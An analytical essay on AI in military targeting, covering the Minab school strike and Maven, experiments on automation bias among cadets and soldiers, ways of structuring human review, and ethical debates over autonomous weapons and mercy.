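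The system also includes generative AI, and one component was Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of the Maven system. No public evidence shows whether Claude handled the file on the school. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government has also acknowledged using AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran.

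The most detailed account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to them, staff entered the school into Maven along with other possible targets, still under its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. On this account, people had mistaken the school for a base years earlier, and the software repeated their error rather than misidentifying the site on its own.

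Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. The officials counted this as overreliance on the software and one of the failures that led to the strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true if Maven worked as Palantir designed it but its users relied on a check that did not exist.

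US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Three weeks after the strike, the Pentagon decided to give Maven stable long-term funding. By then every US regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### Was it just old data?

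In the first weeks after the strike, people with inside knowledge mostly blamed human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime, and that AI was unlikely to be the cause.

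*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Those earlier mistakes by US forces can be explained without blaming Maven. A staff without AI could also have taken the Minab coordinates from the same database and killed the same children.

This account explains where the false label came from, but not why no one corrected it before the launch. Planners knew, or should have known, that the database contained old entries. The law requires them to verify targets partly because records can be wrong, so a wrong record cannot fully explain an attack.

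It also doesn't address the staff who thought Maven was checking for them. They had less reason to check for themselves, and software can contribute to a mistake this way even when it works correctly. The officials who called AI an unlikely cause spoke in March, when investigators still had much to learn. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed overreliance in September. They too were anonymous, but they had probably seen more of the evidence.

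### Was there too little time to check?

Critics of the campaign's speed argue that AI let US forces plan strikes faster than they could check them. Bloomberg's sources partly support this, saying that the pace left less time for further confirmation. CNN's sources also say that commanders put the schedule ahead of the warnings.

The school does not fit this argument well, though, because it could not move. A missile launcher may drive away while an analyst is checking it, but the school had been in the same place, behind its own fence, for about ten years. The US also chose when the war would start and struck the school within hours, so the target must have come from planning done before most of the fighting, when delay would have done much less harm than in the middle of a battle.

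The US military could also have done the checking required. At one hour per target, 25 analysts could review 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Some targets would take longer, and planners probably considered more sites than they struck, but the military could have found the staff or started with a shorter list.

The military may have lacked people skilled in targeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

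The shortage of time therefore resulted largely from decisions about staff, schedule and the size of the attack. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and shortly after the war began Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement", according to Michigan Public (2026). Maven made such an assault easier because planners could produce a long list of targets quickly. A smaller list, made without Maven, might have left out the school, but it might also have included it, because US forces were attacking the base next door and the database recorded the two as belonging together.

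The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. It should be able to show when the school was added to the target list, how long anyone spent reviewing its file, and whether an officer asked for more time and did not get it. If a reviewer had several unhurried weeks and still approved the target, speed was not the main problem.

### Would a check against public maps have worked?

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for more AI in targeting. One idea is for software to look up every target's coordinates on public maps and websites, such as Google Maps, and flag any conflict with the military label for a person to examine. The software could also compare the image used for the original entry with a recent one, as Lewis and Ilachinski suggested in 2022, and flag new walls, gates or playgrounds.

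The school would have been an easy case for such a check. Google Maps showed a school where the database listed a military facility, and a recent image would have shown the playground. The check doesn't need advanced AI, because a person with a web browser could have found the school's website in a few minutes. But software can check every target on a long list, whereas a person may get tired or assume that someone else has done it.

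False alarms would matter less here than they do for software that proposes targets. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five civilian buildings. The check catches four of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real military targets, or about 50, so more than nine in ten of its alerts are wrong. Yet if each alert takes an hour to examine, seven analysts could review all 54 in a working day and take the four civilian buildings off the list. The fifth would remain, so the army would still need its ordinary checks.

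Palantir has already built something similar. After the strike, it added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. They have reportedly caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if the Pentagon published how many errors the features had caught and missed. Palantir has a commercial interest in how well they work. By November, it was promoting its technology as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

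Even perfect image recognition would have helped only if someone had run it on a recent picture of the site and compared the result with the database. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The system may be much better now, but that weakness did not cause the strike on the school.

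Public information also has limits. A school in a village with no internet connection may not appear on any map, and a map may still show a school that closed years ago. If an enemy learned that a map label could stop a strike, it could mark its barracks as a school. An alert should therefore lead to a new review of the site rather than permanently rule out a strike.

Generative AI could add mistakes of its own. Torpey describes a separate case in which a US special operations analyst used a chatbot and got the false answer that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. An invented detail from a tool that checks targets would usually waste an hour, but it could be fatal if it led a planner to think a real school was a disguised base. A simple comparison of coordinates with a map is safer in this respect because an analyst can see what triggered the warning.

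Staff might also rely too much on the new check, as some of them relied on a check they wrongly thought Maven had. Commanders would need to tell them what the new check compares, how old its maps are and which kinds of building it tends to miss.

One of the US military's own analysts had noticed the changes to the building seven years earlier, so the military did not need AI to discover that it was a school. It needed a way to get that information to the people choosing targets. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database might have done this, as might an automatic check just before the war. Either would probably have saved the children if the planners had acted on it. CNN's sources say commanders ignored warnings from people in order to keep to a schedule, which gives some reason to doubt that they would have heeded an alert on a screen. An alert would be harder to ignore if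 it took the target off the list until a named officer had looked at a current image and put it back.

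## Do people still use their own judgement when a machine recommends a strike?

Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, and they carried on when it raised no alarm about the school in Minab. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission. Both are forms of automation bias, which means following a machine when it is wrong and the person could have seen the error. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right, is called algorithm aversion.

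Armed forces often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person approves each strike. This approval lowers the share of civilians among the targets only if the person rejects civilians more often than fighters. In the earlier list of 27,800 names, 35 per cent belonged to civilians. They all stay on the list if an officer approves every name, and if the officer crosses out a tenth of the names at random, about 35 per cent of the remaining names still belong to civilians. To pick out and remove the civilians, the officer needs evidence that did not come from the software, time to examine it, and the power to refuse.

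Either mistake can kill civilians, depending on what the software recommended.

| Software's output | If the officer accepts it | If the officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| "Strike", but the target is civilian | Civilians die | The officer has caught the error |
| "Strike", and the target is military | The attack goes ahead | The target may escape |
| "Stop", and the target is civilian | The officer spares civilians | Civilians die |
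| "Stop", but the target is military | The target may escape | The attack goes ahead |

Critics mostly worry that officers will accept a wrong recommendation to strike. Officers who distrust the software may also ignore a correct warning, in which case the alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed would not save anyone.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

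Kahn and her co-authors use the case to show how much harm algorithm aversion can do. It fits the definition, since the crew went against correct output, but it is less clear that they did so because they distrusted a machine. Arkin suggests that they fitted new information to what they already believed. A crew doing that might have dismissed a correct report from a human lookout just as readily.

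*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents involving US Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. The missiles' tracking and identification systems, which are supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, contributed to the accidents. So did human failures, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

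The airliner would have been saved if the crew had trusted the machine more, but the Patriot crews might have avoided their accidents by trusting theirs less. Teaching soldiers simply to trust AI more, or to trust it less, will therefore prevent some deaths and cause others. Soldiers need to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and very few experiments have tested whether they can.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

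Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In the harder rounds, the picture could hide one of the three features completely.

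In each round, the cadets first gave their own answer. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. The cadets could then keep or change their answer.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. These civilians had done the same task in Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

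| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

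The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice, so it better shows what happens when the software fails. In those rounds, cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians more than one time in six.

Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the AI's advice, so the 45 per cent figures don't support their conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the first answer, but it must also include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four-ninths of these, about 524, should have had AI advice. The table includes 516 rounds, which must be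 nearly all of them. Since the cadets were usually right in practice, most of those who received right advice probably had no reason to change their answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about aversion, though it is good evidence about automation bias.

The gap between cadets and civilians could have several causes. Kahn and colleagues think military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, probably contributed, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were more worried about the dangers of AI and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They were also much better at the task. The civilians' score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, so skill is unlikely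 to be the whole explanation.

The three years between the samples are harder to adjust for. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much since 2022. But in Horowitz and Kahn's own survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most experienced. Three years of using chatbots and catching their mistakes could therefore have made young civilians more careful without any military training. The cadets were also volunteers, and only 45 per cent of the 529 whom the course director invited took part.

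The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other one, so the cadets were trusting a description. Kahn and colleagues regard the greater trust in a tested adviser as well judged, and in ordinary life it would be. In a real headquarters, the description would come from the developer or from the command that bought the system.

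### Soldiers who were warier of the machine

The cadets only had to say whose aircraft they were looking at, whereas *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studies decisions about approving strikes. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system for two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

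Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. The sample was large, the participants served in a military that uses such systems, and they became warier when more civilians were at risk.

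Still, a lower approval rate does not necessarily mean better judgement. Officers who approve fewer AI-recommended strikes of every kind will spare some civilians but also let some fighters go, and they may be no better at telling the two apart. To measure how well they do so, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and compare how often participants rejected those with how often they rejected correct ones.

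Commanders can be warier of AI-produced reports only if the reports show that AI produced them. According to the NZ Herald, the reports that senior Israeli commanders received in Gaza did not show this.

The added detail was an improvement if officers approved more strikes because they could now check the sources, but not if a screen full of data merely reassured them. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show the reasons for a recommendation, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, and that the best designs make people verify the output independently.

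In six experiments in other settings, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*). The Israeli result may differ because lives were at stake in the scenarios. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. If that explains the difference, wariness should be strongest for strikes likely to kill many people and weaker for the routine work before them, such as deciding which names an analyst should look at. Although nobody dies at that stage, a mistake can put a civilian on the list.

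### What labels on a screen changed

AI can also help soldiers while they are looking directly at a possible target. "Vision AI" detects objects in a camera feed, tracks them and labels them, for example as buildings, vehicles or people. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how it might quickly draw a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles.

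The same team, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested this for the Australian Army in 2024. In their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without labels from a commercial system called Athena AI. The labels had no significant effect on their choices in fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. The researchers conclude that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.

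The result is probably weak evidence about targeting from a headquarters. If a participant can already see that a man is carrying a rifle, a label identifying the rifle adds nothing. But an analyst looking at a name on a list cannot see the person, and may have only the information the software has gathered. Labels would also matter more in a dark or crowded scene, where they could help a soldier notice a child or could misidentify a shovel as a gun.

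### Why people feel less responsible

People check more carefully when they feel a mistake would be theirs. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how that feeling changes when software narrows a person's choices. Its 274 online participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

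The researchers told participants that an AI had ruled out unsafe actions. One group could choose from all six actions, and others from four, two or only one. The AI always left the correct action available until the last round, in which every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause it. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Those who felt less responsible did not assign more responsibility to the company that developed the software.

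People were more accurate when their options were narrowed from six actions to one, but not when they were narrowed to two or four. The single-action design therefore produced the best results, but people also contributed least and felt least responsible under it. It performed best partly because the AI made no mistakes until the final round. A real system would sometimes leave the overseer with a single wrong action.

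Officers who see one recommended target and a button to approve it are in a similar position to the participants who were given one action. Those participants could have rejected it, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, and the other groups rejected every action even less often. Faas and colleagues call the option to reject a pseudo-choice, because rejecting everything could not resolve the emergency. Officers usually have a more meaningful choice, because if they refuse a strike, the target stays alive and the army can look again. Refusal becomes a pseudo-choice only if commanders treat every refusal as a failure, or if another officer will soon approve the same target.

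These participants were not soldiers and no one could get hurt, so the size of the effect in war is unknown. But the Israeli officer who felt he added only "a stamp of approval" to Lavender's names described much the same feeling.

### The trouble with a reliable machine

Better software may make people worse at reviewing its recommendations. A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking seems pointless when it rarely turns up a mistake.

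Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80 of them, and 20 get through. The developers then improve the software until only 20 in 1,000 are wrong. If the reviewer still catches four in five, four errors get through. But if the reviewer has stopped checking, all 20 get through, as many as before, and the improvement saves no lives.

Even then, civilians are no worse off than before, as long as the army makes the same number of strikes. But if it uses the time saved on reviews to process 5,000 recommendations, 100 errors will get through, five times as many as with the poorer software.

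In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly did little checking of the names produced by Lavender, an AI targeting system, once a sample had proved 90 per cent correct. Such a result is a good reason to use a system to find leads, but people still need to check them.

None of the experiments above could reproduce this kind of carelessness. In the West Point experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no army would accept in a fielded system, and each cadet finished in about 12 minutes. Officers who have used Maven for two years and rarely seen it fail may behave quite differently.

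### From the laboratory to the headquarters

In a war there are also far more decisions to make. On the first day of the Iran campaign, US forces hit a target about every 86 seconds on average. That figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a strike, because many officers shared the work and planners had prepared targets in advance. But staff numbers may also be falling. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 did work that software can do well, but any of them might also have noticed that a target looked wrong.

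Critics raised the problem of speed at a Washington hearing in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that AI output can seem authoritative, which can encourage people to defer to it. The usual example is the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect.

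The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, goes further in *Designing Lethal Decisions*. It argues that a human override at the last stage is the least reliable way to correct a system's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. This is a sound objection to relying on one officer to override the system at the last moment. It is weaker when the target can't move, as at Minab, because people can review the target weeks before the strike. The human check should therefore come early, while there is still time to look for other evidence.

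The order in which people see the evidence and the advice may also matter. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them a position to defend. A targeting officer often sees the software's recommendation first and never forms a separate view, so the West Point result may understate automation bias in a real headquarters. As a simple safeguard, an analyst could record an assessment of the raw evidence before opening the software's conclusion. This would slow the work down, so commands would have to decide which targets warrant the extra step.

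An army's procedures may matter more than the psychology of the person at the screen. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would come from senior officers' decisions. For example, an officer with no bias toward the software might still approve a name after 20 seconds because the command has said that is long enough.

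This could explain why Israeli personnel were wary of AI in an experiment while Israeli officers described approving its suggestions after barely looking at them. Participants in the experiment were free to say no, whereas in the first weeks of the war commanders wanted more targets and had given permission to rely on the list. Participants may also have been more careful because researchers were watching, and the officers who spoke to journalists may not have been typical. But if the difference is real, soldiers' natural caution offers little protection once their commanders have decided not to require it.

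### An experiment that would settle more

Kahn and colleagues want similar studies with sergeants, older officers and other branches of the armed forces, and suggest testing how procedures affect whole teams. Those studies would help, but the most useful experiment would also measure whether people catch rare errors after a long run of correct recommendations.

A longer version of the trial on old cases could do this, with current targeting staff reviewing cases over several weeks. The software would be wrong in one case out of 50. If 200 officers each reviewed 500 cases with the software, they would encounter 2,000 errors in total, enough to compare different working conditions.

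The researchers would then vary these conditions at random. Some officers would have two minutes per case and others an hour. Some would have orders to approve a recommendation unless they saw a clear reason not to, and others would have to write down their own evidence for each approval. The software would also sometimes recommend stopping a strike, to test whether officers who reject a wrong recommendation to strike also ignore a correct one to stop. The researchers would count both the civilians each group approved for attack and the real military targets it rejected.

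If the officers with an hour caught most of the errors and those with two minutes caught few, the army would know how many reviewers it needs, or how many strikes it can responsibly make. If the orders made more difference than the time, it would have to rewrite the orders. If even the officers with an hour missed most of the errors, their approval would offer little protection, and the army would need a different check.

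Armies could continue the test in daily work by occasionally planting a known error in the queue of targets, as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. The system would have to block strikes on planted targets automatically, in case a reviewer approved one. Commanders could then learn from each miss that reviewers were not checking carefully enough, before anyone died.

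## What is lost when no person can refuse to kill?

So far, the main reason for keeping a person in charge of each strike has been that the person may catch the machine's errors. That reason would disappear if machines made fewer errors than people. Suppose an autonomous weapon followed the laws of war better than soldiers do. It would attack fewer civilians by mistake, judge proportionality at least as well and, as Arkin hoped, never fire in anger. Nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, but imagining one helps separate the objections that better engineering could answer from those it couldn't.

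### The soldier who does not fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was probably carrying a message to an officer. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and that the man was a hundred yards away. But he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was a fellow creature, and "you don't feel like shooting at him".

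The philosopher Michael Walzer retells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with other cases in which soldiers would not shoot an enemy who was bathing or smoking a cigarette. The law allowed them to shoot, as it allows soldiers to shoot even a sleeping enemy soldier.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a harder case in his book *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was hiding in the mountains of Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six came past with goats and circled the position. She was carrying a radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scouting for them arguably counted as taking a direct part in the fighting, which would have made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Scharre thinks a machine built to attack every lawful target would have shot her.

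In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use stories like Walzer's to make an argument separate from their worry about the supply of targets. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do. But the law never obliges soldiers to attack, and because some hold back, a war usually does less harm than the law allows. In a shorter essay, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, they call the legal maximum a "ceiling" and the harm that armies actually do a "floor". A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would raise the floor to the ceiling, killing more people without breaking the law.

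They also think that choice matters apart from the number of deaths. As long as a person decides, the attacker and the target can both believe that things might end differently, even if only on a whim. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom they quote, writes that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target".

An officer can still refuse to launch an autonomous weapon, but must decide before knowing whom it will encounter. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who defends such weapons, reports the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell's objection that the moment of firing is the last chance to reconsider. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, a detail nobody could have known the day before.

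How much this matters depends on how often soldiers hold back. Suppose there are 100 enemy soldiers in a valley, all of them lawful targets. Human soldiers would kill 60 of them, and 10 civilians by mistake, so 70 people would die. Machines would kill all 100 but only 2 civilians, so 102 people would die. The machines would kill 8 fewer civilians but 40 more enemy soldiers. But if the human soldiers would have killed 95 of the enemy and the same 10 civilians, the total would be 105, and the machines would cause fewer civilian deaths and fewer deaths overall.

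Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Walzer has a handful of stories, and Marshall's figures on soldiers who did not fire are unreliable. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that autonomous weapons might be justified, despite the loss of human choice, if they reduced suffering dramatically. But they want a strong case for this before an army uses them.

### Pity and hatred

A person who is free to spare an enemy out of pity may also kill a civilian out of hatred. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and never gives way to anger. Real soldiers are frightened and tired, and they misjudge people. A fair comparison must include the civilians that soldiers kill on purpose as well as the enemies they spare.

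Mercy can also lead to deaths, since an enemy soldier who is spared may later kill someone. Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the unintended consequences of sparing lawful targets are more likely to make war less humane than more humane. Scharre's team let the girl go, and then had to deal with the fighters. Mercy may also be unfair. Orwell spared a man who seemed similar to himself, but a soldier may feel less pity for an enemy who looks or dresses differently.

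Heller has a good case against relying on soldiers' feelings to protect civilians. But Shany and Shereshevsky are defending something narrower, the freedom not to attack a lawful target, and an army can keep that freedom without giving anyone more freedom to break the law. Software could block unlawful attacks while a person remained free to refuse lawful ones, so a missile would be launched only if the attack passed both checks. The software would protect civilians from an angry soldier, and a person could still spare a lawful target like the man with the trousers.

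This arrangement would be slower, and it would fail if the enemy jammed the radio link between the person and the weapon. Speed matters most against incoming missiles, which carry no people, so an army could allow more autonomy there. Giving up speed would be harder in a fight between large numbers of drones and soldiers, where waiting for a person's answer might mean losing.

### Could an army program mercy?

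An autonomous weapon doesn't have to attack everything the law allows. Arkin's ethical governor allowed an attack only if an order required it, and commanders already use rules of engagement stricter than the law. A commander could forbid the weapon to fire on anyone who appears to be a child, whatever the child is doing. If the sensors worked, that rule would spare the girl with the radio every time, even when the soldiers nearby were more frightened or less decent than Scharre's team.

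Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon with built-in restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that any state plans one. They also worry that a machine made to imitate human mercy might imitate fear and revenge too. A plain rule about children avoids that problem because it isn't modeled on human behavior.

Rules of this kind would protect some people better than pity does, but would leave out others. Orwell's runner was probably carrying a message, and no army that wanted to win would order its weapons to ignore messengers. A commander will mostly require mercy where it doesn't hurt the army's chances of winning, whereas a soldier sometimes spares a person the command would rather have killed. The enemy could also exploit a fixed rule by sending more children with radios. Soldiers' reluctance to shoot children has the same weakness, and may be why the Taliban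 used a girl.

Human restraint is also harder to remove than programmed restraint. A government that wanted its troops to stop sparing people would have to persuade or frighten thousands of them, and some would still refuse. With autonomous weapons, a few people could delete the rule about children from every machine in one update, and they would all follow the new version. Armies could make this harder, for instance by requiring several officials to approve the change, as Arkin's governor required two keys to alter its legal prohibitions.

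### Does it matter who decides?

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns had studied autonomous weapons as a UN investigator of unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asks whether these weapons can choose targets properly and whether they should. He would compare their performance with people's rather than with perfection, because soldiers comply so poorly with the law. But he thinks they should not choose targets, even if they would save many lives, because leaving the decision to a machine violates the target's right to dignity.

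A person can plead with a soldier and hope he will relent, but a machine leaves them nobody to appeal to. This objection rests on the idea that whoever decides to take a life should be able to understand what a life is. The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law. He argues that a system of justice for human beings has to rely on human reason, and Shany and Shereshevsky quote him as saying that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." Others start from Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a person as a mere object. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) cites Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who think that programming a robot to kill people treats them as mere objects.

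The dignity argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warn against basing the case for a ban mainly on the danger to civilians. Such a case would imply that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe, and it would fail if the technology improved.

Heller replies by asking what difference the kind of error makes to a dead civilian. In the valley, human soldiers killed ten civilians and machines killed two. On Heyns's view the army should still use the soldiers, so eight more civilians would die to avoid a wrong in how the machines kill. It is hard to see how respect for human dignity could require the deaths of eight people who would probably prefer to live, unless the dignity of the enemy soldiers, or the extra deaths among them, outweigh the civilian lives saved.

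Scharre is not convinced by the dignity argument either, in spite of the girl. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* cites, and then disputes, his view that war has no tradition of giving enemies a dignified death. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, treats dignity arguments as claims to moral rights that soldiers do not have under present law. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the possibility that a precise weapon that kills at once offends dignity less than a crude one that leaves someone to die slowly without treatment.

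Older weapons also pose a problem for critics of autonomous weapons. An artillery crew firing over a hill cannot see whom the shell will hit, and the people on the other side cannot plead with the crew. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) points out that we don't expect soldiers to reflect on the gravity of every shot. Heller compares autonomous weapons with the Mark 46, a homing torpedo, and the CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a Mark 46 when it detects a submarine. He also mentions "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at places where the enemy might be without knowing who is there.

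Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that these weapons recognise a much narrower range of targets than the AI systems that worry them. They add that a soldier who fires into a wood understands what it means to kill whoever is in it. That is true, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon into the same wood understands it too. The two cases differ in how long the weapon searches after the last human decision, how wide an area it covers and how many kinds of target it may attack. An autonomous weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes is closer to a torpedo than to a drone that searches a city for a week.

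The philosopher Leonard Kahn writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on why all autonomous weapons, and no other weapons, violate dignity. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow defends the intuition that there is something wrong with autonomous weapons, but admits that the strongest form of this intuition holds only if the robot itself is the killer. If the robot is merely a tool of the person who sends it, then whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as does what counts as an insult to the dead. Such a convention can still be worth keeping, and people who consider it a special insult to be hunted by a machine are not making a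 technical mistake. But the convention might not survive a war in which machines killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers would have.

The comparison with older weapons does not excuse autonomous ones either. Many states have banned anti-personnel landmines, largely because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A good autonomous weapon could, but like a mine, it would give its target no chance of a reprieve. Dignity is a good reason to prefer a human decision if the results would be similar, but a poor one if many more civilians would die as a result.

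### When killing becomes routine

Heller assumes that the worst acts in war come from passion. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that some of the worst killing has been calm and well organised. They fear that autonomous weapons would reduce crimes of anger but make calm, organised killing easier.

Their explanation comes from Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. He identified three conditions that weaken their usual reluctance:

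- **Authorisation.** Someone with legitimate authority orders or approves the violence, and those who carry it out no longer feel that the decision is theirs.
- **Routine.** The organisation breaks the work into small tasks, so that people attend to the details and rarely have occasion to ask whether they should be doing it.
- **Dehumanisation.** The victims become members of a category instead of individuals. The killers also lose something, because they stop seeing themselves as people who make choices.

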